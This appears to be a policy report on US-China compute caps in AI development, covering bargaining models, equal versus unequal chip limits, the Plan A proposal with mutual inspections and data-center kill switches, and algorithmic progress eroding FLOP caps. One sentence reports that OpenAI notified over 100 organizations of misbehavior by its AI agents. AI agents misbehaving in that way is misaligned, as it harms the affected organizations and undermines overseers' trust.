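Parrack argues that if the lead that matters is in chips, the leader can slow its research and still keep most of its advantage. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, half of which it uses for research. The United States could match that research with half a unit and have 8.5 left, 17 times what China would have for everything else. Alternatively, it could use twice as much compute as China for research, let its lead in capability grow, and put the rest into safety, security and deployment.

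Parrack adds that a slower, steadier pace might not delay the leader at all if it prevented accidents like OpenAI's. By late October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its AI agents.

The calculation treats each country's chips as a single pool, an assumption that fits China better than the United States. American chips belong to competing companies, and a leading one has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If China pooled its chips in a national project, each American company could have far less than nine times the project's compute. The argument also depends on the United States keeping its export controls. Even if the argument holds, it gives the leader a reason to accept a limit on research but not on chips.

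### Limits on the rival

A joint cap also restrains the rival, and Gan's simulation suggests that this becomes valuable after the first year. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries develop AI at full speed. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, and is only slightly lower, at 27%, if both pause for 12 months. After that, a leader still pausing alone would be overtaken, but a joint 24-month pause could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

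In this simulation, the rival's promise mainly lets the leader pause for longer. But these figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country builds AI that surpasses the best human experts. If the follower's program stays dangerous until it also reaches that level, a joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk only to 79%, which makes the pause hardly worthwhile.

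A cap can also protect the leader against the risk of losing. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) compares the competition to a 10-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably run, but two runners who both start at mile zero should cancel the race if they can agree to. When rivals are nearly equal, each faces a serious chance of defeat, so each gives up less and avoids more by agreeing to a truce. Goldstein and Salib concluded that Washington had a reason to cooperate when DeepSeek's R1 appeared to close the gap in early 2025, although many Americans took it as a reason to race harder.

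Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the analogy is weakest when the leader is well ahead. A footrace has a finish line and a fixed prize, but in AI a bigger lead may bring a bigger prize. In their example, a country whose AI is 5% better captures about 5% more of the world's output, while one whose AI is 10% better captures 20% more. They call this momentum. It would arise if AI sped up economic or military growth and the gains went back into better AI. Each increase in the lead would then be worth more than the last, giving a country that is already ahead good reason to keep extending its lead.

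Whether the footrace argument applies to the United States therefore depends on whether the lead that matters is in capability or in chips. With a capability gap of a few months, the two countries look nearly equal and a truce seems sensible. An advantage of seven or nine to one in chips looks more like starting the race at mile 9.5, particularly if AI systems do a growing share of the research. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has grown during 2026, which makes momentum more plausible and a truce harder to justify to the leader.

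Goldstein and Salib also differ from Anthropic on when to negotiate. Anthropic would have Washington negotiate from a large lead, because that gives it more influence over the terms. But a government with a large lead has the least to fear from a race, so it may see no need to negotiate. A leader is most likely to want a deal while it is unsure that it will win.

### How much would a leader give up?

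Gan combines several of these motives in one game, in which each country chooses to pause or advance. Each values survival at Y = 1 and full strategic control at an additional Z = 4, and expects a share χ = 0.5 of that control. Advancing costs c = 0.8 and pausing costs d = 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy the value of both survival and control. Its probability is p₀ = 10% if both countries pause, p₁ = 20% if one advances and p₂ = 40% if both do.

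| Outcome for one country | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (cooperation) | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| Both advance (race) | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| It advances and the other does not respond (breakout) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| It waits while the other advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the game, not as estimates. Cooperation yields 1.5 more than a race, 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from lower costs. But a country does even better by advancing while the other holds back, so without monitoring both advance and end up with 1.0.

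In Gan's game, a pause leaves each country's share of control unchanged. This report extends the game by letting a cap reduce the leader's share, to see how much of its lead the leader might give up. Suppose the leader expects 60% of control in a race, and a cap would leave it with a share s and give the rest to the rival. Racing is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.6 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.24 to the leader, and the cap is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4s) − 0.2 = 0.7 + 3.6s. The two are equal when s is 0.15, so the leader would accept any share above 15%. The table repeats the calculation for a less dangerous race, and then for a case where the same amount is subtracted for pausing as for racing.

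| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Cost of pausing | Value of racing to the leader | Smallest share the leader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 1.24 | 15% |
| 15% | 0.2 | 2.09 | 39% |
| 15% | 0.8 | 2.09 | 55% |

If a race were no more dangerous or expensive than a pause, the threshold would be 60% and the leader would concede nothing. In this game, the leader makes concessions only because it fears a catastrophe or wants to save money. A president who thinks the danger is modest and sees AI spending as a source of growth rather than a burden is close to the bottom row and would give up about five percentage points.

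At these thresholds the leader gains nothing from the deal, so the deal leaves it nothing to pay for inspections. But in Gan's model, each country must pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. If a race carries a 40% risk and each side takes 12 months to catch a breach and respond, monitoring costs raise the leader's minimum share from 15% to about 47%. The follower would need at least 39%, so the leader's share would have to be between 47% and 61%. If the risk is 15%, no division would satisfy both countries.

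Within that range, the leader does best with about 52%. If it kept its full 60%, the follower would gain less from the agreement and be more tempted to cheat, so more monitoring would be needed. That monitoring would reduce the leader's payoff by more than the larger share would add, leaving it with 1.58, compared with 1.71 at 52%. Gan finds that a larger share for the leader can also limit how long cooperation lasts. If the leader would hold 60% of control in a race and keeps that share during the pause, cooperation can last less than three months, compared with almost 19 months when the shares are equal.

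Nobody knows how to measure a share of control, and different inputs would change all these figures. The figures still illustrate how a smaller lead could serve the leader's own interests. A follower with more to lose from a broken agreement needs less monitoring, so easier enforcement offsets part of what the leader concedes.

More fear of a race does not always help. When Gan also ran the game with the 80% risk from the simulation, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating until safety research had made a race less deadly.

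### Promises that outlast the balance of power

Even a bargain that both sides prefer to a race may fail because neither can commit to keeping it. James Fearon called this a commitment problem in a 1995 article on the causes of war, as did Robert Powell in a 2006 one. If power is shifting, the rising state will later be able to demand better terms, and it can't bind itself now not to. The declining state may then prefer to fight now, even though both would be better off with a lasting settlement.

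Under a cap meant to reassure a rival, each country has reason to doubt that the other will keep restraining itself. The follower worries that the leader will do so only until a decisive advantage comes within reach. Hendrycks and Khoja say, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The leader worries that the follower will abandon the limits after catching up. If China had equally good models, along with the strength in manufacturing and robotics that Astral Codex Ten describes, it might decide that it no longer needed the limits. By then the leader would have given up the advantage that had persuaded China to negotiate.

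A freeze keeps the gap in capability constant but does not solve this problem. Gan points out that both countries can keep accumulating chips during a pause, so a secret program that starts later can move faster. Each country's ability to break out of the freeze therefore increases while the balance that inspectors see stays the same. Powell's theory concerns shifts in power that both sides can see coming, but here a government could misjudge how much time it had.

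States can try to rely less on promises. Hendrycks and Khoja would have each side keep its projects visible and open to sabotage, so that the other could stop a violation itself. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory at the frontier, with American and Chinese chief executives and equal control, which would give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time. Neither would have to trust the other with a lead. But the laboratory would have to stay ahead of every other project, and each government would suspect the other of running a better one in secret.

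The leader could also give up its lead in stages. In Powell's account, bargains break down when power shifts too far too fast, so small reductions are safer than a large one. After each stage, the leader could check that the rival had kept its side of the bargain and stop if it had not. But the rival would still face most of the American lead until the last stages, with only the leader's promise that those stages would happen.

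## How do equal and unequal caps differ?

A leader can give up part of its lead through a symmetric cap, which sets the same limit for both sides, or an asymmetric cap, which sets different limits or duties. Whether a cap is symmetric is a poor guide to who gains, because the two sides start with different levels of compute and capability.

Suppose a leader has nine units of chips and a follower has one, which is roughly the central estimate for the United States and China. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader would do research three times as fast as the follower. This rule fits Parrack's estimate that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute works about 1.9 times as fast.

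| Rule | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Ratio | Leader's speed advantage in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 3 |
| Both cut by half | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 3 |
| Both give up half a unit | 8.5 | 0.5 | 17 to 1 | 4.1 |
| Equal ceiling of 3, at first | 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.7 |
| Equal ceiling of 3, once the follower has filled it | 3 | 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 3, leader cuts | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.3 |
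| 5 to 3, follower builds | 9 | 5.4 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.3 |

### Who would sign which version

A freeze requires the leader to give up only future growth, so Washington would find it the easiest version to sign. Whether the follower should sign depends on how the ratio between their stocks would change without a freeze. Suppose the leader doubles its stock from 9 units to 18 in a year. If it gained 31 times as much as the follower, as IFP expected for 2026 under a complete and watertight ban on chip exports, the ratio would rise to 14 to 1, and the follower would have done better to freeze. If it gained only four times as much, which is close to IFP's estimate with sales of the B30A chip, the ratio would fall to about 5.5 to 1, and the follower would have been much further behind under a freeze.

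A negotiator could describe cuts as equal if both sides lose the same percentage of their chips or the same number. Equal percentage cuts leave the ratio of their chip stocks unchanged. If both sides scrap half their chips, each does research about 30% more slowly, which helps if the worry is runaway AI, but the leader is still three times as fast. Cutting the same number of chips from each side is worse for the follower. If each gives up half a unit, the leader loses about 6% of its stock, the follower loses half, and the ratio rises to 17 to 1.

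An equal ceiling of three units would cut the leader's chips by two-thirds and let the follower triple its own. The follower would readily agree, but the leader would do so only if it badly feared the race. The follower would still have to acquire the additional chips. If its stock grew by half each year, it would take 2.7 years to reach the ceiling, and the leader could prolong that by keeping its export controls. The height of the ceiling matters just as much. An equal ceiling of nine units would freeze the leader's stock but would not restrict the follower for years.

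In *alesziegler's quick takes*, a forum user suggests that neither country will accept a subordinate position, so the likely futures are a continued race or an equal cap. That may well be right about what the two governments would tolerate, but if only one country could reach the cap, the other would still be subordinate.

A ratio of 5 to 3, which the United States and Japan accepted for battleships in 1922, would bring the two sides close to a tie in research without giving them equal numbers of chips. To reach it, the leader could cut to 1.7 units, giving up more than four-fifths of its chips, or the follower could build up to 5.4. A follower that cares only about relative power should be indifferent between the two, since the leader's research would be about 1.3 times as fast either way. But the two sides together would hold 2.7 units after the cuts and 14.4 after the build-up, so anyone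 who fears losing control of AI would much prefer the cuts. American chip companies and their customers would prefer the build-up. A president who agreed to the build-up would have to explain why the United States was helping its rival increase its chips more than fivefold.

The square root also makes a 5 to 3 ratio look closer to a tie than it would be in other uses of AI. If the number of AI workers a country can run is proportional to its chips, the leader could run 67% more AI workers.

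National totals can also mislead in the other direction, since competing companies divide the American chips among themselves. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which predates the group's work on a deal, put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. Suppose both countries hold three units, four competing American companies share theirs equally, and China puts all of its units into one national project. The Chinese project would have four times the compute of any American company and would work twice as fast. A leading country that wanted to keep its companies separate would need a higher cap than its rival just to stay level.

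### Plan A, a deal that ends near a tie

The most detailed proposal for an equal arrangement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on July 9, 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote a little of the plan but is not a listed co-author, explains the terms.

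The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, so the governments can order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They then locate the chips already in use. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and officials can trace the rest through the makers' customer records. All the chips they find go into licensed data centers. Each country's auditors can inspect the other's centers and confirm that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. According to Astral Codex Ten, that equipment would take a year or two to get ready.

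The research itself becomes public, which Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls central to the plan. Roughly, everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or model designs, and anyone can run any experiment that one researcher can run. If one country objects to a laboratory's work in the other, the two governments discuss it and may agree to ban it. The data centers that serve customers stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

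From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train more capable models under a common capability ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, which assumes they can measure capability well enough to know where the ceiling is. People everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at systems that match the most brilliant humans, and spend the following years using them to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

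Under these terms, the leader loses its lead in capability without being ordered to hand it over. The ceiling stops the leader from advancing while the follower learns from published research how to reach the same level. The duty to publish is another equal rule that affects the two countries unequally, because the leader has more unpublished methods to reveal.

A common ceiling doesn't equalize chips, however. A country with nine times as many chips could run nine times as many copies of the best permitted model. One consequence could be uneven economic growth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they started at the same size, America's would be nine times as large after ten years and could easily crush its rival, without either country breaking the ceiling. The plan tries to deal with this by confining AI-driven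 growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

The plan also has to stop a country from leaving the deal with what it has accumulated under it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the method, "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips need encrypted messages from China to keep working. China accepts a similar vulnerability, with data centers in Canada. If the deal collapses, each country can destroy the computing power the other has added since signing.

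This threat should contain the danger known as "dry tinder". If chips pile up while the deal holds capability back, the deal's collapse could set off a much faster intelligence explosion than an ordinary race would have produced. Forethought argues that this is a small drawback for someone who already thinks a race would almost certainly end in extinction. For someone who puts that risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, the buildup could make things much worse.

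One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a variant that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms advance, though more slowly. The commenter guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave fewer chips available for a sudden advance in AI, but if it restricted both countries in the same proportion, it would keep the trailing country near its present share of the world's chips. Beijing would probably like it less than the original proposal.

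### Why each country would agree

In the scenario, the United States has a significant lead in both models and chips by 2029, and its lead in chips widens its lead in models. The AI Futures Project therefore says that power "would not concentrate by default" in China's hands. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese government shares American worries that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and perhaps threatening human survival. But it knows that it is losing, so an enforced tie would be better than the result it can expect from the race.

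Washington's reason for accepting a tie is that it has lost control of events. Whenever officials propose slowing down, analysts reply that China would carry on alone and gain a dangerous advantage, so only a joint limit avoids the objection. The AI Futures Project also sees little value in winning. It expects a race to end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and it doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead or to use it to slow down. A president who believes this has little to lose by accepting a tie.

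Few presidents may believe it, and this is the scenario's weakest point. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario stipulates a wise America and requires only the other countries to behave believably. Much work went into explaining why China would agree, but the American decision is partly assumed, even though the United States is the country with a lead to lose.

### A deal that watches only the leader

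Duties can also be unequal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, sketches a mostly one-sided agreement to monitor a leader with about 80% of the chips. Unlike Plan A, which opens both countries to inspection, this agreement requires little of the follower.

This makes some sense if the follower has too few chips to overtake anyone quickly. Suppose the leader holds 80% of the chips and the follower holds the other 20%. The leader could promise to use no more than a quarter of its chips for research, which would equal the follower's entire stock, and let inspectors confirm it. Even if the follower then put every chip it had into research, this very unequal rule would leave the two about level in research, and the leader would still have three-quarters of its chips for customers, defense and safety work.

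The follower would have a strong reason to sign, since it could inspect its rival's data centers without opening its own. The leader would sign only if it badly wanted to reassure the follower, perhaps because it feared an attack, or if it got something else in return. The leader would also need a way out of the one-sided terms once the follower's stock of chips grew. A clause that extended inspection to the follower when it passed, say, 30% of the chips would give the leader some protection, but someone would have to detect when the follower had crossed that threshold.

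Plan A puts the international agreement before any serious American regulation. But less than a month after publishing it, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it might be good to start with domestic limits, which would amount to a cap on the leader alone.

### Terms that only one capital would accept

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A has no terms both Washington and Beijing could accept. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and eventually a position near the frontier, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would reject a deal that kept a decisive American advantage because it would see the deal as containment by technical means. Better inspections can show whether a country is complying, but they cannot make the terms worth accepting.

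Some Chinese commentary already fits the second half of this dilemma. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that Chinese experts saw little difference between these executives and the politicians who refused to slow down. The experts said both groups wanted to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. A freeze at 9 to 1 would give this interpretation plenty of support, although a party-controlled newspaper is not a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders think in private.

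One possible answer, from Astral Codex Ten's case for the plan, is that powerful AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. If a slow path still brought cures for cancer and triple-digit growth, both countries could be far richer than they are now. But Friedman is talking about relative power, and Plan A evidently treats that as a concern too, or it would not need to monitor each country's growth.

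A stronger answer is that the dilemma depends on how dangerous the race appears to be. In the version of Gan's game with monitoring costs, the two countries could reach a deal if a race carried a 40% risk of catastrophe, but not if it carried 15%. Friedman's argument therefore applies well to two governments that consider the danger modest, as they probably do today, and less well to the frightened governments in Plan A's 2029 scenario.

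Friedman doubts that fear would be enough even then. Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker domestic AI industry to a stronger international one that exposed sensitive research and loosened the Party's control. An American president could not simply order private laboratories to comply, since Congress, the courts and the states all have a say, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman thinks the plan in effect assumes that the American government can direct industry as China's does, and that China would be as open to audits as America.

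The one-sided agreement would spare China most of that openness, but it would make the American half of the problem worse.

By Friedman's account, Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3% to 15%, depending on the author, and estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse, and would treat Plan A as a distant endpoint. This approach is safer for the leader at each step, but it leaves open who will be ahead at the end, which was the original disagreement.

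### A follower that does not expect to lose

Plan A's explanation of why China would sign depends on China expecting to lose. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, questions whether China would expect that. The critic puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and lists areas where China leads, including batteries, solar panels, rare earths, power plants, industrial robots and older kinds of chips. The American lead may grow or shrink, and AI may not advance fast enough for such a lead to bring dominance. Even if it would, China's leaders might not expect it. The critic finds it hard to believe that a rising and confident power would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it did not expect.

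One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that the argument for why China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the author argued that an American government facing an equal rival would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind generally has the most to gain. The author added that neither the author nor the critic was confident about whether China would catch up, and the critic accepted the answer.

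The reply gives only one country a reason to want a cap at any given time, but a deal needs both. If everyone agreed that the United States would win, only Beijing would want a cap, and the reverse would hold if everyone agreed that China would win. Both would want one only if each feared losing. This could happen if American officials were thinking of Chinese factories and robots while Chinese officials thought of American chips, or if neither side could tell how much an eight-month lead mattered. Better information about who was ahead might therefore make a deal harder to reach.

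The critic also objects that the two countries would have no procedure for settling disagreements under the common ceiling. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American ones want a ban, so the US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. In general, nations ban a practice if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Both countries would have the same ceiling, but the stronger one would have more say over where it was set. The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even this loose arrangement was better than the status quo.

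Equal vulnerability could also have unequal effects. The critic suggests that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain an advantage by triggering the mutual destruction of data centers. American officials who foresaw this would object to the arrangement. Chinese officials might object too, fearing that an unstable American president would trigger it on a whim. Friedman adds that data centers built to be easy to destroy could tempt either side to strike first during a false alarm because, unlike a survivable nuclear force, they would not survive an attack if their owner waited.

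### Threatening the follower into a deal

The leader can partly influence the follower's expectations. In October 2026, Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed that the United States prepare to throttle China's AI progress through trade, and use the threat to bring about a mutual deal. Beijing might sign if the threat made racing look worse than a joint cap. This approach is much harsher than the one in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), which urged the two countries to back one laboratory together.

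Chips are the obvious thing to withhold. In the earlier example, the following year's ratio was 14 to 1 with a complete export ban and 5.5 to 1 with large sales. A follower that expected 14 to 1 would gain from every version in the table except equal cuts in units, which would raise the ratio to 17 to 1.

A threat like this also changes what the leader will accept. Suppose that a race in Gan's game carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, that monitoring costs nothing, and that throttling would raise the leader's expected share of strategic control in a race from 60% to 80%.

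| | Leader's expected share in a race | Smallest share it would accept in a deal | Largest share the follower would let it keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without throttling | 60% | 39% | 80% |
| With throttling | 80% | 58% | 99% |

Without throttling, both countries would prefer an equal split to a race. With throttling, the follower would accept almost any deal, but the leader would refuse an equal split because it could do better by racing. The range of possible deals is as wide as before but closer to what the leader wants. Monitoring costs would narrow both ranges and could eliminate them. So if the threat of throttling were strong enough to make Beijing negotiate, Washington could also conclude that it no longer needed to offer an equal split, unless American leaders wanted one for other reasons, such as a greater fear of catastrophe.

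A threat is also unlikely to reassure Beijing. Throttling would be the very coercion it fears, and even if it gave in, it would wonder what Washington would demand next. Friedman says the Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to the regime's security, so Beijing might respond by spending more on its own chips and waiting.

A threat could do some good if it came with a reward that the leader could not easily take back. Under the 5 to 3 rule, for instance, the United States could sell China the extra 4.4 units of chips at the start, in exchange for inspections and a limit on further growth. Washington could later refuse spare parts and newer models, but it could not undo the sale. An annual license to buy chips would reassure Beijing much less, since Washington could threaten not to renew it. Selling early would be riskier for the leader, which would give up much of its leverage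 before knowing whether the follower would keep the bargain. Controls that let the leader switch the chips off remotely would reduce that risk but would bring back the follower's fear of coercion.

Washington would also have to convince Beijing that it was ready to carry out the threat, and to drop it if Beijing signed a cap. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a choice in American technology controls between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, but considers a middle path more likely than either. A government that sells some chips for commercial reasons while restricting others would have trouble persuading Beijing that a complete cutoff was coming, or that signing a cap would bring lasting relief.

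## What happens to a compute cap when algorithms improve?

A cap in FLOP limits how much arithmetic a developer can use to train a model, but better algorithms can produce a better model from the same arithmetic. Analysts account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with half the arithmetic, each FLOP counts for twice as much effective compute.

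Suppose two states sign a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and algorithmic efficiency then triples every year, a rate used here only for illustration. After three years, a training run at the cap would match one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing, which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

To keep effective compute constant, the two states would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and it would reach 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s, which the draft lets anyone own without inspection, can finish a run of that size in roughly a week. A single H100 could do it in about four months. Sixteen chips would have needed two years to reach the cap set at signing. To restore that margin, the states would have to lower the limit on uninspected clusters from 16 chips to about a sixth of one chip.

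Even as algorithms improve, a cap on run size would remove a large part of the growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar improves by about 1.5 times a year and that spending on hardware grows by 2.5 times, which together have let the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. It estimates that effective compute, which also counts algorithmic improvements, grows about tenfold a year. On those figures, algorithms account for the remaining factor of 2.5, and only that growth would continue under a cap. How long the cap stays useful depends on how fast algorithms actually improve.

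### How fast algorithms improve

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are between twofold and tenfold a year, with wide margins of error. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compared four of them. After adjustment for cheaper hardware, the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell 2.7-fold a year. The figure for image recognition was 2.5-fold. The fourth estimate was only about 9% a year, because it leaves out every gain that depends on the size of the training run.

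Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a much higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. It includes post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one), which most published estimates capture poorly because developers disclose so little about it.

Researchers reach these numbers in two main ways. One is to pick a level of ability, find the AI models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. Only a handful of models may qualify, so the results can be absurd. Epoch AI found one rate of 30,000 times a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model of compute, time and ability to many AI models at once. This usually assumes that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date, which they don't. According to Epoch AI, one critic thinks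 that correcting this assumption could cut the growth rate in a leading estimate by a factor of up to nine.

Epoch AI itself also finds a rate of ten times a year suspiciously high. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so the rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains much of the gain.

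Agreement between estimates of algorithmic progress can mislead, because the estimates may rest on different kinds of evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that put the halving time at eight, six and seven and a half months. One describes training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the prices of running open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate of improvement at roughly two to six times a year.

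The highest systematic estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It draws a trend line through the models that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model, and finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. In the discussion below the paper, a reader objected that a few inefficient models drive the result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so the next model to match them with less compute seems like an enormous advance.

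The objection is fair, but the higher figure is useful to a follower, which may want to know how soon it can match a particular American model, however inefficiently that model was trained. A negotiator setting a cap needs to know how much better the best possible 10²⁴ FLOP model gets each year. Epoch AI comes close to measuring this by comparing two models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which Epoch AI calculates as a gain of two to five times a year.

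The lowest estimates of algorithmic progress come from laboratory experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for gains of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had used statistical methods in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and found a rate of roughly three times a year. The table shows how the various rates would affect a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

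| Source of the rate | Gain in efficiency per year | FLOP at signing that a legal run would match after three years | Time until the cap must fall to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, only gains that work at any scale | 1.09 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | over 50 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | 2.1 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
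| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| MIRI, upper figure | 60 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 years |

At Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress, a training run within the cap would match one using twice Grok 4's training compute within three years. At the lowest rate, the cap would hardly weaken during a politician's entire time in office. The difference between these rates depends largely on whether algorithmic progress requires ever larger training runs.

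### Gains that need large runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by less than a factor of 10, or less than a factor of 100 when the team added plausible figures for improvements it could not test.

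They then trained models of different sizes. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The advantage grew with the size of the run. If that trend is extended to the scale of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, switching to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a factor of roughly 3,360, or nearly 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from the first two changes, which save more compute at larger scale.

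This matters for a cap because part of the measured progress was growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers that keeps doubling in size without changing in design. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM seems to grow by 63% a year. If a treaty held the size of training runs constant, that growth would stop. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) states more generally that if progress depends on scale, a developer with a small compute budget gains less capability from the same inventions than one with a large budget.

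A cap could also make new methods harder to find, because some ideas do little in a small model and a great deal in a large one. Epoch AI suggests, for instance, that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of effort. A researcher limited to 10²⁴ FLOP won't discover methods that work only at 10²⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this problem, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that model, progress under a fixed cap eventually stops, even if AI systems produce a huge number of new ideas.

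But I would not count on such a complete stop. The gain of 3,360 is for runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about an eightieth of the proposed cap. Developers would therefore keep everything they gained from transformers, and another invention as important could help just as much under the cap. The table row that gives a cap more than 50 years assumes no such invention.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were also tiny. They trained LSTMs with under 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Their total seems sensitive, since they revised it down from 6,930 to 3,360. Ho and colleagues had looked in their historical data for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. Epoch AI adds that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data. If most progress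 now comes from better data, a cap on the size of training runs may slow progress much less than their results imply.

### The leader and the rival under the same limit

In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished two effects of greater efficiency: whoever has the most compute gets better results, and more developers can afford a given level of ability. Without a cap, the leader usually benefits before its rivals do. It can use a new method in the largest training run and reach abilities that nobody else has, while the follower is still catching up with the previous year's abilities.

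A common cap on run size takes away that head start. Either country can complete many runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so a new method is worth as much to the follower as to the leader once both know it. Better algorithms also let the follower match existing models with less compute. Grok 4 used 500 times the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If that limit stayed fixed, China could legally train an equally good model after 5.7 years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or after 2.7 years if it rose tenfold each year. A fixed cap would therefore slowly erase the advantage of the large models that the United States built before signing.

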